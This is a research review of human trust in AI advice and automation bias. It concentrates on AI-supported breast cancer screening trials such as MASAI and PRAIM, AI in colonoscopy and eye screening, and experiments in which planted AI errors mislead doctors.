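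Repeated use can remove algorithm aversion or even reverse it. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, had 87 people forecast river levels for a flood-protection agency over ten rounds. All received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The advice in the first round was bad, and following it cost 30% of the starting money. Immediately afterwards, the two groups did not differ in how much their use of advice changed. Over the remaining rounds, in which the advice was good, the weight people gave to the algorithm rose by about 0.3 more than the weight given to the expert, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully). The sample was small, and the screen displayed the adviser's average past error, which may have helped people see the first round as an exception.

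MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a person and see no need for the decision to reflect someone's individual circumstances. They tend to welcome AI for detecting fraud but resist it for medical diagnosis, so algorithm aversion can lead a patient to reject an AI without having seen it fail.

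*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the gullet, found that doctors disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. The study suggests algorithm aversion as a possible reason. The doctors' confidence in their own judgement could be enough to explain these decisions, since experts remained more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was right.

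### How trust falls and recovers

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used bets to measure trust. Participants saw a question, an AI's answer and its stated confidence, then bet up to ten cents on their own judgement of whether the answer was right. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers. One group saw ten answers with reliable confidence scores, then five confidently wrong answers, then 45 more with reliable scores. This group bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw only reliable scores. Correct answers given with low confidence reduced trust less than confidently wrong ones did.

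One confidently wrong answer produced no clear drop in betting. Three lowered bets by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, and further errors did not lower them any more. In the group that saw nine such answers, people correctly judged 72% of the AI's answers up to the fortieth question and 84% after it, but their average bet rose only from 5.6 cents to 5.8. They had largely relearned when the AI was right before they were willing to bet more on it.

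A single early error can still lower people's stated trust in AI. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third. Trust dropped at once and recovered far more slowly than people's ratings of how reliable the answers were. One error mattered more here than in the study by Dhuliawala and colleagues, perhaps because it came before participants had seen many correct answers, or because this experiment asked people about their trust instead of measuring their bets.

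Trust can also recover when a system has not improved. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust in a robot that helped people to bathe fell when its errors began, then rose almost to the starting level while the errors continued. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust in a robot that delivered building materials. Trust averaged 65.3 at the start, 76.5 after a success and 57.0 after a failure. It rose to 65.6 when the robot displayed a sad face and apologised, although the apology gave people no reason to expect a better delivery next time. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews other robot research, which finds that trust falls most after the first failure and that people adapt more easily to failures they can predict. People seem to respond to how surprising a failure is at least as much as to how often failures occur.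 If an organisation's staff regain trust in a system after an incident, that does not show that they now judge it correctly.

### Fluent answers and explanations

Someone who cannot check an answer is likely to judge it by how it sounds. When a person explains something clearly and confidently, that is some evidence of knowledge, because it is hard to do without understanding the subject. A language model can write just as clearly and confidently when its answer is wrong as when it is right, and when it does, the quality of the writing doesn't help the reader tell which answers are right.

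In a 2025 experiment by He and others, people judged loan applications with an AI whose accuracy the researchers had fixed so that participants received both good and misleading advice. Conversational explanations, including some generated by a language model, raised people's trust and confidence. They also increased overreliance and left people with a poorer understanding of the features behind the AI's predictions, especially when the explanations seemed fluent and human-like. Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026), who describe the experiment in *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, a review of 24 recent works, call this the "fluency trap".

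Average accuracy can hide this harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, only the AI is right in 150 and only the person in 50. If fluent wording makes the person 10 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong, the team gains 15 correct answers and loses 5. A trial would show an improvement, even though the person is no better at spotting errors and makes five more errors of commission. If the AI were right in only half of the disagreements, the same wording would not improve accuracy.

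Explanations work better when they direct people to something they can inspect. Samu and colleagues cite a study by Cho and others in which highlighted regions helped people assess the alignment of medical images more precisely, without increasing their workload or changing their trust. In work by Morrison and others on disaster damage, causal explanations reduced overreliance on wrong predictions, but only when the AI had located the damage well.

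### Workload and the cost of checking

Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was to monitor the automation. These people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. The lapses in the busier version therefore happened because the tasks competed for attention. Someone who also has to manage fuel and hold a course has good reason to watch the automation less closely when it seems to be working.

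Checking takes time as well as attention. Suppose the emergency manager has a map of 400 buildings and needs three minutes to compare each one with aerial photographs, or 20 hours for them all. If the crews leave in two hours, he can check 40 buildings, and he must either accept the map for the other 360 or do without it. Telling him to be vigilant would not help, because he lacks the time. The problem is worst when verifying an answer takes nearly as much work as producing one, because the AI then saves little effort for people who check it. Haste may also be one reason people follow a faulty robot in an emergency.

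Designs that encourage checking have the same problem. According to Samu and colleagues, interfaces that asked people questions to make them reflect often reduced both performance and trust because of the extra effort. In another experiment they review, explanations helped groups resist wrong advice but slowed their decisions. If a hospital adds such a step without allowing more time for each case, staff may click through it.

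### Learning without the right answers

People can correct misplaced trust only if they find out when the AI was wrong. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 members of the British public 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Each came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a reliability score and a map of the regions that influenced the result. The researchers did not tell participants the true diagnoses. Although participants could earn a bonus for estimating the AI's accuracy well, their trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They had little chance to improve because they could judge the AI only by its own scores and their untrained eyes. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment also needed feedback to learn which AI assistant to follow.

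In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), outcome feedback generally raised people's trust in the AI and their performance over time. But when following the AI had produced a worse result than the person's own judgement would have, trust fell in the next task and the person's errors grew. People gave too much weight to a single outcome, which is weak evidence about a system that is better on average.

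People who work with AI often get lopsided feedback on its mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 women in a screening programme have cancer, and that an AI flags 45 of them along with 5% of the healthy women. It will flag about 543 women, of whom only one in twelve has cancer. Follow-up tests will reveal hundreds of false alarms to the radiologist within weeks, but the five missed cancers may not be found until a year or more later, perhaps at another hospital. She is likely to trust the AI too little when it flags a woman and too much when it doesn't, although false suggestions also mislead radiologists.

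### Why general advice to trust more or less fails

People tend to rely too much on AI when its record is clean, its wording is fluent, its misses have gone undiscovered or their workload is heavy. They tend to rely on it too little when they have seen its errors, get frequent false alarms or are confident in their own judgement. A hospital that tells all its radiologists to be more sceptical may help those who have never seen the AI fail, but it will lead those who already dismiss good advice to dismiss more of it. Telling them all to trust the AI more has the reverse effect. Neither instruction suits the radiologist in the screening programme, who needs to take the flags more seriously and search the unflagged images harder.

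General instructions also change how often people follow the AI without helping them see when they should. The review of complacency research found that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in experts or novices. This may not hold for training that shows people particular failures. In the study by Ventura and colleagues, only one specific briefing reliably changed the calibration of people's case-by-case judgements. It showed that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the AI's result. But the set of 15 cases people saw accounted for much more of the variation than anything the researchers told them beforehand.

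## Where does AI improve diagnosis, and how is the work divided?

Some of the best evidence that AI improves diagnosis comes from breast-screening programmes, and their results depend heavily on how they divided the work. Programmes can decide in advance which images the AI sorts, when radiologists see its output and who settles disagreements. This lets them manage how much radiologists rely on the AI without telling radiologists how much to trust it.

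### Two readers for every mammogram

In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. A radiologist who suspects cancer recommends recalling the woman for more tests.

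Programmes have different rules for doubtful cases. In Germany, the two radiologists read independently, and if either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader can see the first reader's verdict, and either can refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. British services send some cases to an arbitration panel.

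Double reading takes a lot of scarce staff time, mostly to confirm that women don't have breast cancer. Britain has about 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), an account of Google's research with the National Health Service (NHS). Pairs of readers also miss cancers. Lång and colleagues report that in 20–30% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, the earlier mammogram already shows highly suspicious signs.

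*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of 13 publications, found three broad ways to use AI in screening. AI can act as an independent second reader, determine how many people read each image, or only mark images for people who make all the decisions.

### The MASAI trial

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, known as MASAI, used AI both to sort examinations and to mark them. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. AI-supported reading worked as follows:

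1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The developers had set the scale so that each score would cover about a tenth of examinations.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score from the start.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists read the images without these marks first, then turned them on.
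4. The radiologists cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a consensus meeting. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's score to influence how they read the images. They expected the radiologists to search harder when cancer was likely and to recall fewer healthy women when it was unlikely. In the first 39,996 women screened with AI, one in 14 examinations with a score of 10 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. The AI had therefore separated a small group of examinations where cancer was fairly common from a large group where it was extremely rare. The difference may have been partly due to the radiologists' behaviour, since they knew the scores and two of them read each of the riskiest examinations.

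Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1%, so they didn't simply follow the AI.

AI-supported reading found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, while standard reading found 262, or 5.0 per 1,000. The radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group, and 76 more turned out to have cancer, so there were only seven more false alarms. They also did 44% fewer readings (61,248 against 109,692).

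The trial cannot show which part of the arrangement produced the gain, because every woman in the AI group was screened under the full arrangement. It also took place at a single reading centre, with one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

### What the extra cancers mean

Finding more cancers is a benefit only if earlier treatment helps the women who have them, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers over the next two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

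The researchers decided beforehand to count AI-supported reading as acceptable ("non-inferior") if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the criterion. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is correct about the counts, 82 against 93, but the difference could be chance.

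Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was clearly higher with AI. It follows from the counts of cancers found at screening and afterwards:

Sensitivity = screen-detected cancers ÷ (screen-detected cancers + interval cancers)

With AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Without AI: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

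Most of this improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If AI had reduced interval cancers from 93 to 82 without finding more cancers at screening, sensitivity would have risen to about 76%. Overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused symptoms or death, also raise sensitivity as much as dangerous ones do.

Over the two years, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers about equal, so the 65 extra diagnoses must be cancers found earlier than they otherwise would have been, cancers that would never have caused harm, or the result of chance.

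The types of cancer suggest that many were worth finding. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and had not spread to the lymph nodes. AI did not increase the detection of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that often raises concern about overdiagnosis. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), judged that the pattern suggested "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". That may prove right, but the trial's outcomes did not include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. If the AI is mostly finding cancers early, the next screening round should find fewer cancers.

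Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for mortality. But a rate that is no worse is weak evidence that fewer women will die. The published results did not cover cost-effectiveness. Many Swedish regions have already started using the method, according to Lund University. Saving radiologists' time is a good reason to use it even if mortality stays the same.

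### Other ways to divide the reading

Another approach is to hide the AI's output until both radiologists have decided, so that it cannot influence their first look. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested this on 15,356 women in Germany. Cases that received the AI's highest score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist was suspicious. Doctors found 115 cancers, ten of which only the AI had flagged, but the approach also led to 149 more recalls.

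MASAI's radiologists found far more extra cancers for each extra recall. One likely reason is that a hidden third reader can only add cases to the conference, whereas a score that radiologists see may also lead them to drop a weak suspicion.

The AI and the radiologists in the German study made different mistakes. The AI detected 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, a type that is often hard to see, while the average radiologist detected about half. But the AI missed 13 cancers overall, including four of the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a less aggressive type. These numbers are small, and in MASAI slightly fewer lobular cancers were detected in the AI group than in the control group.

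AI can also replace one of the two radiologists. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. Lehnen and colleagues estimated that if AI had replaced one of their radiologists, they would still have found all ten extra cancers that the AI detected, but would have missed four or five that the replaced radiologist would have found.

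*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes Germany's PRAIM study, which kept both radiologists and used AI to help them. The AI labelled more than half of the examinations "normal" in the work list and provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these suspicious images without any marks. If they cleared the woman, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

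Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations (less than 1%). They changed their minds in 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it.

PRAIM's analysis included 461,818 women, but the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and some used it to read the "normal" cases, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Women whose examinations were read without AI were therefore more likely to have cancer. The researchers corrected for this statistically, which considerably widened the difference from the raw detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. More than half of the estimated increase consisted of in situ cancers, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here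 than in MASAI.

| Division of work | Study | Cancers found | Women recalled | Radiologists' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sends cases to one or two readers and marks images | Hernström and colleagues | 29% more | 8% more (may be chance) | 44% fewer readings |
| AI is a hidden third reader | Lehnen and colleagues | 9.5% more | 22% more | 61% more consensus cases |
| AI replaces one of two readers | ScreenTrustCAD, in Eisemann and colleagues | 4% more | 4% fewer | One fewer initial reading per case |
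| AI labels normal cases and questions some clearances | PRAIM, in Eisemann and colleagues | 18% more | 2.5% fewer (may be chance) | Not compared with usual reading |

The studies in the table differed in their software, countries and methods, so the table is not a ranking. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined the non-randomised studies and found that screening with AI detected 22% more cancers. In randomised and paired trials, the average increase was 13%, but the interval included no benefit. For this reason, they treat MASAI as their main reference point.

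### Thresholds and disagreements

People set the AI score thresholds that determine who needs a second reader or a recall, and they decide what happens when the AI and a radiologist disagree.

MASAI's workload shows how much depends on the threshold. Let h be the share of examinations that get a second reader and c the share that go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look again. The average number of readings per woman is then:

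Readings = 1 + h + 2c

In the AI group, h was 7.2% and c was 3.8%, which gives 1.15 readings per woman. Standard double reading needs about 2.07, so the AI approach saves about 45% of readings, close to the reported 44%. If two readers had also read the examinations with scores of 8 and 9, h would have been about 23% and the reduction about 37%. A second reader could then have caught cancers the first reader missed in this group, where first readers found one cancer in every 212 examinations.

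A programme could also go further and leave the images with the lowest AI scores unread. In the first part of MASAI, that would have saved about 80% of the readings and missed six of the 244 cancers that screening found. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose images the AI had labelled normal, and 20 of them (one in 95) had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving these images unread would have cut recalls to 15% below the rate without AI, while detection stayed about 17% higher. But radiologists did read the images, and the calculation assumes that the AI would perform as well if nobody checked the ones it labelled normal. Women whose cancers were missed as a result could also reasonably object.

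The British GEMINI study, in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (2026), compared two thresholds for an AI that flagged additional cases for review after the usual reading. The looser threshold, which the service used, flagged 1,345 cases, leading to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 additional cancers. In a simulation, the stricter threshold flagged 896 cases and would have led to 45 recalls and the detection of ten additional cancers. The looser threshold therefore found one more cancer but required 449 more reviews and ten more recalls. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a programme weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm and a radiologist's time.

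The right threshold also varies by place. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts recall rates at 10–12% in the United States and about 3–7% in organised European programmes. The rate in MASAI was about 2%, so a threshold that suits Malmö may be far too strict or too loose elsewhere. O'Hare reports in *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* that when researchers ran Google's AI alongside normal screening at 12 London sites, it initially recommended more recalls than the study's target allowed. After they adjusted the threshold, the AI still recommended more recalls than the human readers did.

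The rules for handling disagreements between readers can undo part of the benefit of using AI. Some British breast screening services send a case to arbitration only if the two readers disagree, while others do so whenever either reader recommends a recall. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) used old NHS records to estimate the effect of replacing the second reader with AI. Before arbitration, detection rose from about 8.6 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women. Arbitration readings increased by 60%, but total reading time fell by about a third.

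In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) then had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases under their services' usual rules. After arbitration, one person plus AI was only non-inferior to two people. The panels removed many of the AI's false alarms, but according to Xi and Golden they also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer. Most of these cancers were found only between screenings or at the next round.

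This was underreliance by definition, but the panels did not know what would be found over the next 39 months, and some of the signs may have been too faint to distinguish from the AI's many false alarms. A programme could try offering women in such disputed cases an extra scan or an earlier screening, so that the panel would not have to choose between a full recall and three years without another test.

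### Colonoscopy and eye screening

In colonoscopy, AI helps by marking possible growths on the live video while a doctor guides the camera through the bowel. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

An early trial by Repici and colleagues in 2020, described by Sánchez, randomly assigned 685 patients to colonoscopy with or without this help. The detection rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without. In another trial, by Wang and others, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without. Detection therefore improved among doctors whose rates without AI were very different. In the Repici trial, the improvement came mainly from adenomas smaller than 10 mm, which are less dangerous than large ones. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed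 or died of bowel cancer, so the doubt about the extra breast cancers applies here too.

The doctor still does most of the work in colonoscopy, because the software can mark only what the camera shows. By contrast, an autonomous system can screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, without a specialist looking at the photographs of the eye. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, one such system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration.

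Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients at a clinic have the disease. With these figures, the system would correctly refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 healthy patients, whom an eye specialist could then examine and reassure. No specialist would see the 13 missed patients until their next screening or until they had symptoms. Nobody at the clinic judges whether to believe a particular result, so the regulator that approves the system and the clinic that adopts it have to decide whether its overall error rate is low enough to trust it.

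### Why AI may suit these tasks

These tasks share several features that could explain why AI helps, but none of the trials tested this explanation by varying the features and comparing the results.

Each task involves a narrow question, such as whether an image shows signs of cancer, and a biopsy or specialist examination can often confirm or rule out a positive result soon afterwards. In mammography and colonoscopy, the AI also marks a place for the doctor to inspect, which is much easier than judging an answer of "cancer" with no location. In GEMINI, readers dismissed more than half of the additional cases after looking at earlier mammograms, which the AI had not used.

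Checking an alert also takes little time relative to the harm of missing a cancer. In PRAIM, the median reading time for examinations in the safety net was 99 seconds. At that speed, reading the 2,233 cases in which radiologists saw an alert took about 61 hours, or 18 minutes for each additional cancer, not counting consensus conferences and further tests. Few other uses of a radiologist's time are likely to be as productive. By contrast, a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis for a patient with several vague symptoms may have to repeat most of the reasoning. In the one randomised trial of such open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, a language model brought no clear improvement.

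MASAI found that radiologists did better with AI than without it, but the trial had no group in which AI read alone, so it can't show whether the team did better than AI would have. Its results are therefore compatible with the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that teams choosing between set options tend to do worse than their better member. The study by Lehnen and colleagues comes closer to showing that a team can outperform both members, because the AI flagged 102 cancers, the two radiologists found 105, and together they found 115. But the combination also led to 149 more recalls than the two radiologists would have made without the AI, so it was better overall only if finding ten more cancers is worth those extra recalls.

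## What happens to a diagnosis when the AI is wrong?

The screening trials measured the combined effect of the AI's right and wrong outputs. Doctors may seldom see wrong outputs in ordinary work, so researchers study these separately by planting errors or collecting cases in which a real system failed. These experiments show how a doctor's judgement changes when the AI is wrong, but the harm in a real clinic also depends on how often the AI is wrong there.

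### False suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image, which they believed came from an AI but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

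When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated mammograms correctly about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. The very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was, a mistake that would send healthy women for more tests in a clinic.

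The share of wrong suggestions, 12 in 40, is far higher than in clinical use. It brought the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy on the 40 images down to about 62%. If only one suggestion in 50 had been wrong, and they had reacted in the same way, their accuracy would have been

0.98 × 79.7% + 0.02 × 19.8% = 78.5%

so the wrong suggestions would have cost them about one percentage point. But they might not have reacted in the same way. Someone who meets a wrong suggestion in almost every third case has many chances to become suspicious. Someone who meets one in 50 may follow it even more readily, like the people in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment who stopped noticing what a steady routine missed. The experiment therefore exaggerates how often an AI misleads radiologists, but it may understate how easily.

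The radiologists also never rated the images without suggestions, so the 80% figure includes any help they got from correct suggestions. The fall from 80% to 20% is therefore probably larger than it would be if incorrect suggestions were compared with none.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and others in which incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Hiding the AI's marks until the radiologist has read the image doesn't seem to protect screening programmes much from automation bias. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and others in which radiologists followed a wrong AI result in 36% of the altered cases when they saw it first, and gave up a correct answer for it in 34% when they saw it only after their own reading.

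### Does experience protect doctors?

Three other small studies compared beginners with more experienced doctors. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either about right or badly wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without AI. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians the records of children, some with a software suggestion about whether the child had autism.

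| Study | What the percentages measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings, AI right → AI wrong | 80% → 20% | 82% → 46% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct choice of next step, AI right → AI wrong | 77% → 45% | 91% → 89% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI → false AI alarm | 63% → 23% | 63% → 63% |
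| Leroy and colleagues | Correct decisions, AI right → AI wrong | 69% → 0% | 56% → 67% |

Beginners did much worse in every study when the AI was wrong, but the most experienced readers did so only in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The samples are too small to give reliable percentages. The aneurysm study had three readers at each experience level, and only two of the eight records in the autism study came with a wrong suggestion.

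One possible reason for the difference is that the right answer was clearer in some cases than in others. The residents in the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues read written descriptions, so someone who knew what the words implied could see that a low risk estimate didn't fit them. When the estimate was wrong, the advanced residents' median confidence in it dropped from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, while the beginners' dropped only from 4 to 3. Neighbouring BI-RADS ratings can both look defensible on an image, so even an expert has less evidence for rejecting a wrong suggestion. None of the studies tested this explanation.

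Beginners' mistakes were also dangerous. When the AI rated a malignant case as lower risk than it was, the share of early-stage residents who chose the right next step fell from 92% to 48%.

### Cancers the AI did not mark

An AI can also mislead a radiologist by failing to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas and scored each mark from 10 to 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

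On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The AI's false marks unexpectedly improved the readers' specificity, which rose from 21% to 39% among the 14 healthy women who had them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these women. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall her when they read without AI. The AI put three marks on her images, none with a score above 35, and only two readers then wanted to recall her. The low scores may have reassured them.

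Both changes would also appear if the readers had become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. All ten read without AI first, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the order. But a general reluctance to recall patients seems unlikely to have removed almost half of the readers' sensitivity on exactly the cancers that the AI had missed.

Eye-tracking showed that on the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a drop of only 6%. If they looked at the cancers themselves about as often as before, many of the detections were lost because readers dismissed signs they had seen. Telling radiologists to search unmarked images harder would then solve only part of the problem.

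Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors set the AI's threshold to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers can dismiss false marks. They also want no increase in marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. A lower threshold catches more cancers by marking more areas, so the two aims conflict unless the AI improves.

Another eye-tracking study had a more favourable result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists from ten institutions read screening mammograms with and without AI. They detected cancer more accurately with AI and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas, according to RSNA (2025). The two results are compatible because Taib and colleagues deliberately filled their test with AI errors.

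### Language models and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half of the physicians received recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

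Graders scored each physician's reasoning without knowing the physician's group. Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The errors affected only half of the cases, so if the groups did equally well on the others, the loss in the affected cases was about 23 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

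In the trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the harm. It also had no group that worked without AI, so advice that was wrong half of the time might still have been better on average than none. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later tested a remedy other than training.

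### Correct advice that doctors do not use

Early trials of language models suggested the opposite failure, in which physicians don't make use of a model's correct answers. Goh and colleagues (2024), whose trial Sánchez describes, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose complex written cases with their usual resources or with those resources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse with the model to 8 points better, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians had written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted them, but the trial did not test these explanations.

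Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied how radiologists combine an AI's prediction with their own reading. AI predictions did not reliably improve the radiologists' diagnoses, but information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent although both came from the same image, a mistake called correlation neglect that Kong and colleagues later modelled. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist using AI.

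Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested older models with doctors who had little practice using them. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a more recent trial in Pakistan, which 58 of 60 trained physicians finished. Those who could use a language model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources, and took about the same time per case.

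The trial had no untrained group either, so we can't tell whether the training explains the different result. Goh and colleagues' physicians also had less room to improve, since they scored 74% without the model, compared with 42.6% in the trial with training. These scores are only roughly comparable because they come from different cases.

Even with training, the physicians scored 11.5 points lower using the model than the model did alone. But they did better than the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed, according to LUMS, the university in Lahore where the trial's leaders work. Physicians and the model together could therefore do better than either alone if the physicians knew when to keep to their own judgment.

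Other trials have found smaller gains. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians decided how to manage five written cases, including which tests and treatments to choose. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case.

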